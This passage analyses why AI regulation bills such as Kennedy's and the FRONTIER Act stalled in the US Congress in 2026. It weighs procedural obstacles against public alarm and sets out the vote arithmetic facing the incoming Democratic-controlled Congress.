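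The evidence for the structural explanation is more direct. One senator's objection stopped Kennedy's bill, just as one had stopped Hawley's. The June draft covered matters under the jurisdiction of up to eight committees, and the months before an election left little time for anything new. None of this depended on Trump. Yet the chip measures came close to enactment under the same structure once the leaders and chairs wanted them. The rules make it easy for a few people to block a bill, and the public's general support for regulation had not yet made doing so politically damaging for them.

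Public alarm probably had some effect. It helps explain why a Republican who had been wary of new agencies sponsored the FRONTIER Act, though preemption may have attracted him as much as the danger did. But Congress had little time to respond in 2026. The break-ins became public in July, the companies' leaders called for restraint in September, and members left to campaign soon afterwards. Supporters in 2023 had nineteen months between Altman's testimony and the end of the Congress. An advocate who thinks pressure works slowly could reasonably say that the 2026 pressure has not had enough time.

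The next Congress will be a better test of party control than of public alarm. Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, largely because of the cost of living, an unpopular war with Iran and anger at Trump. From January, a bill that every Democrat supports will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, down from nine in 2023, and a Democratic Speaker will decide what reaches the House floor. Trump has threatened to veto any "insane" bills. If he vetoes an AI bill, an override will take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
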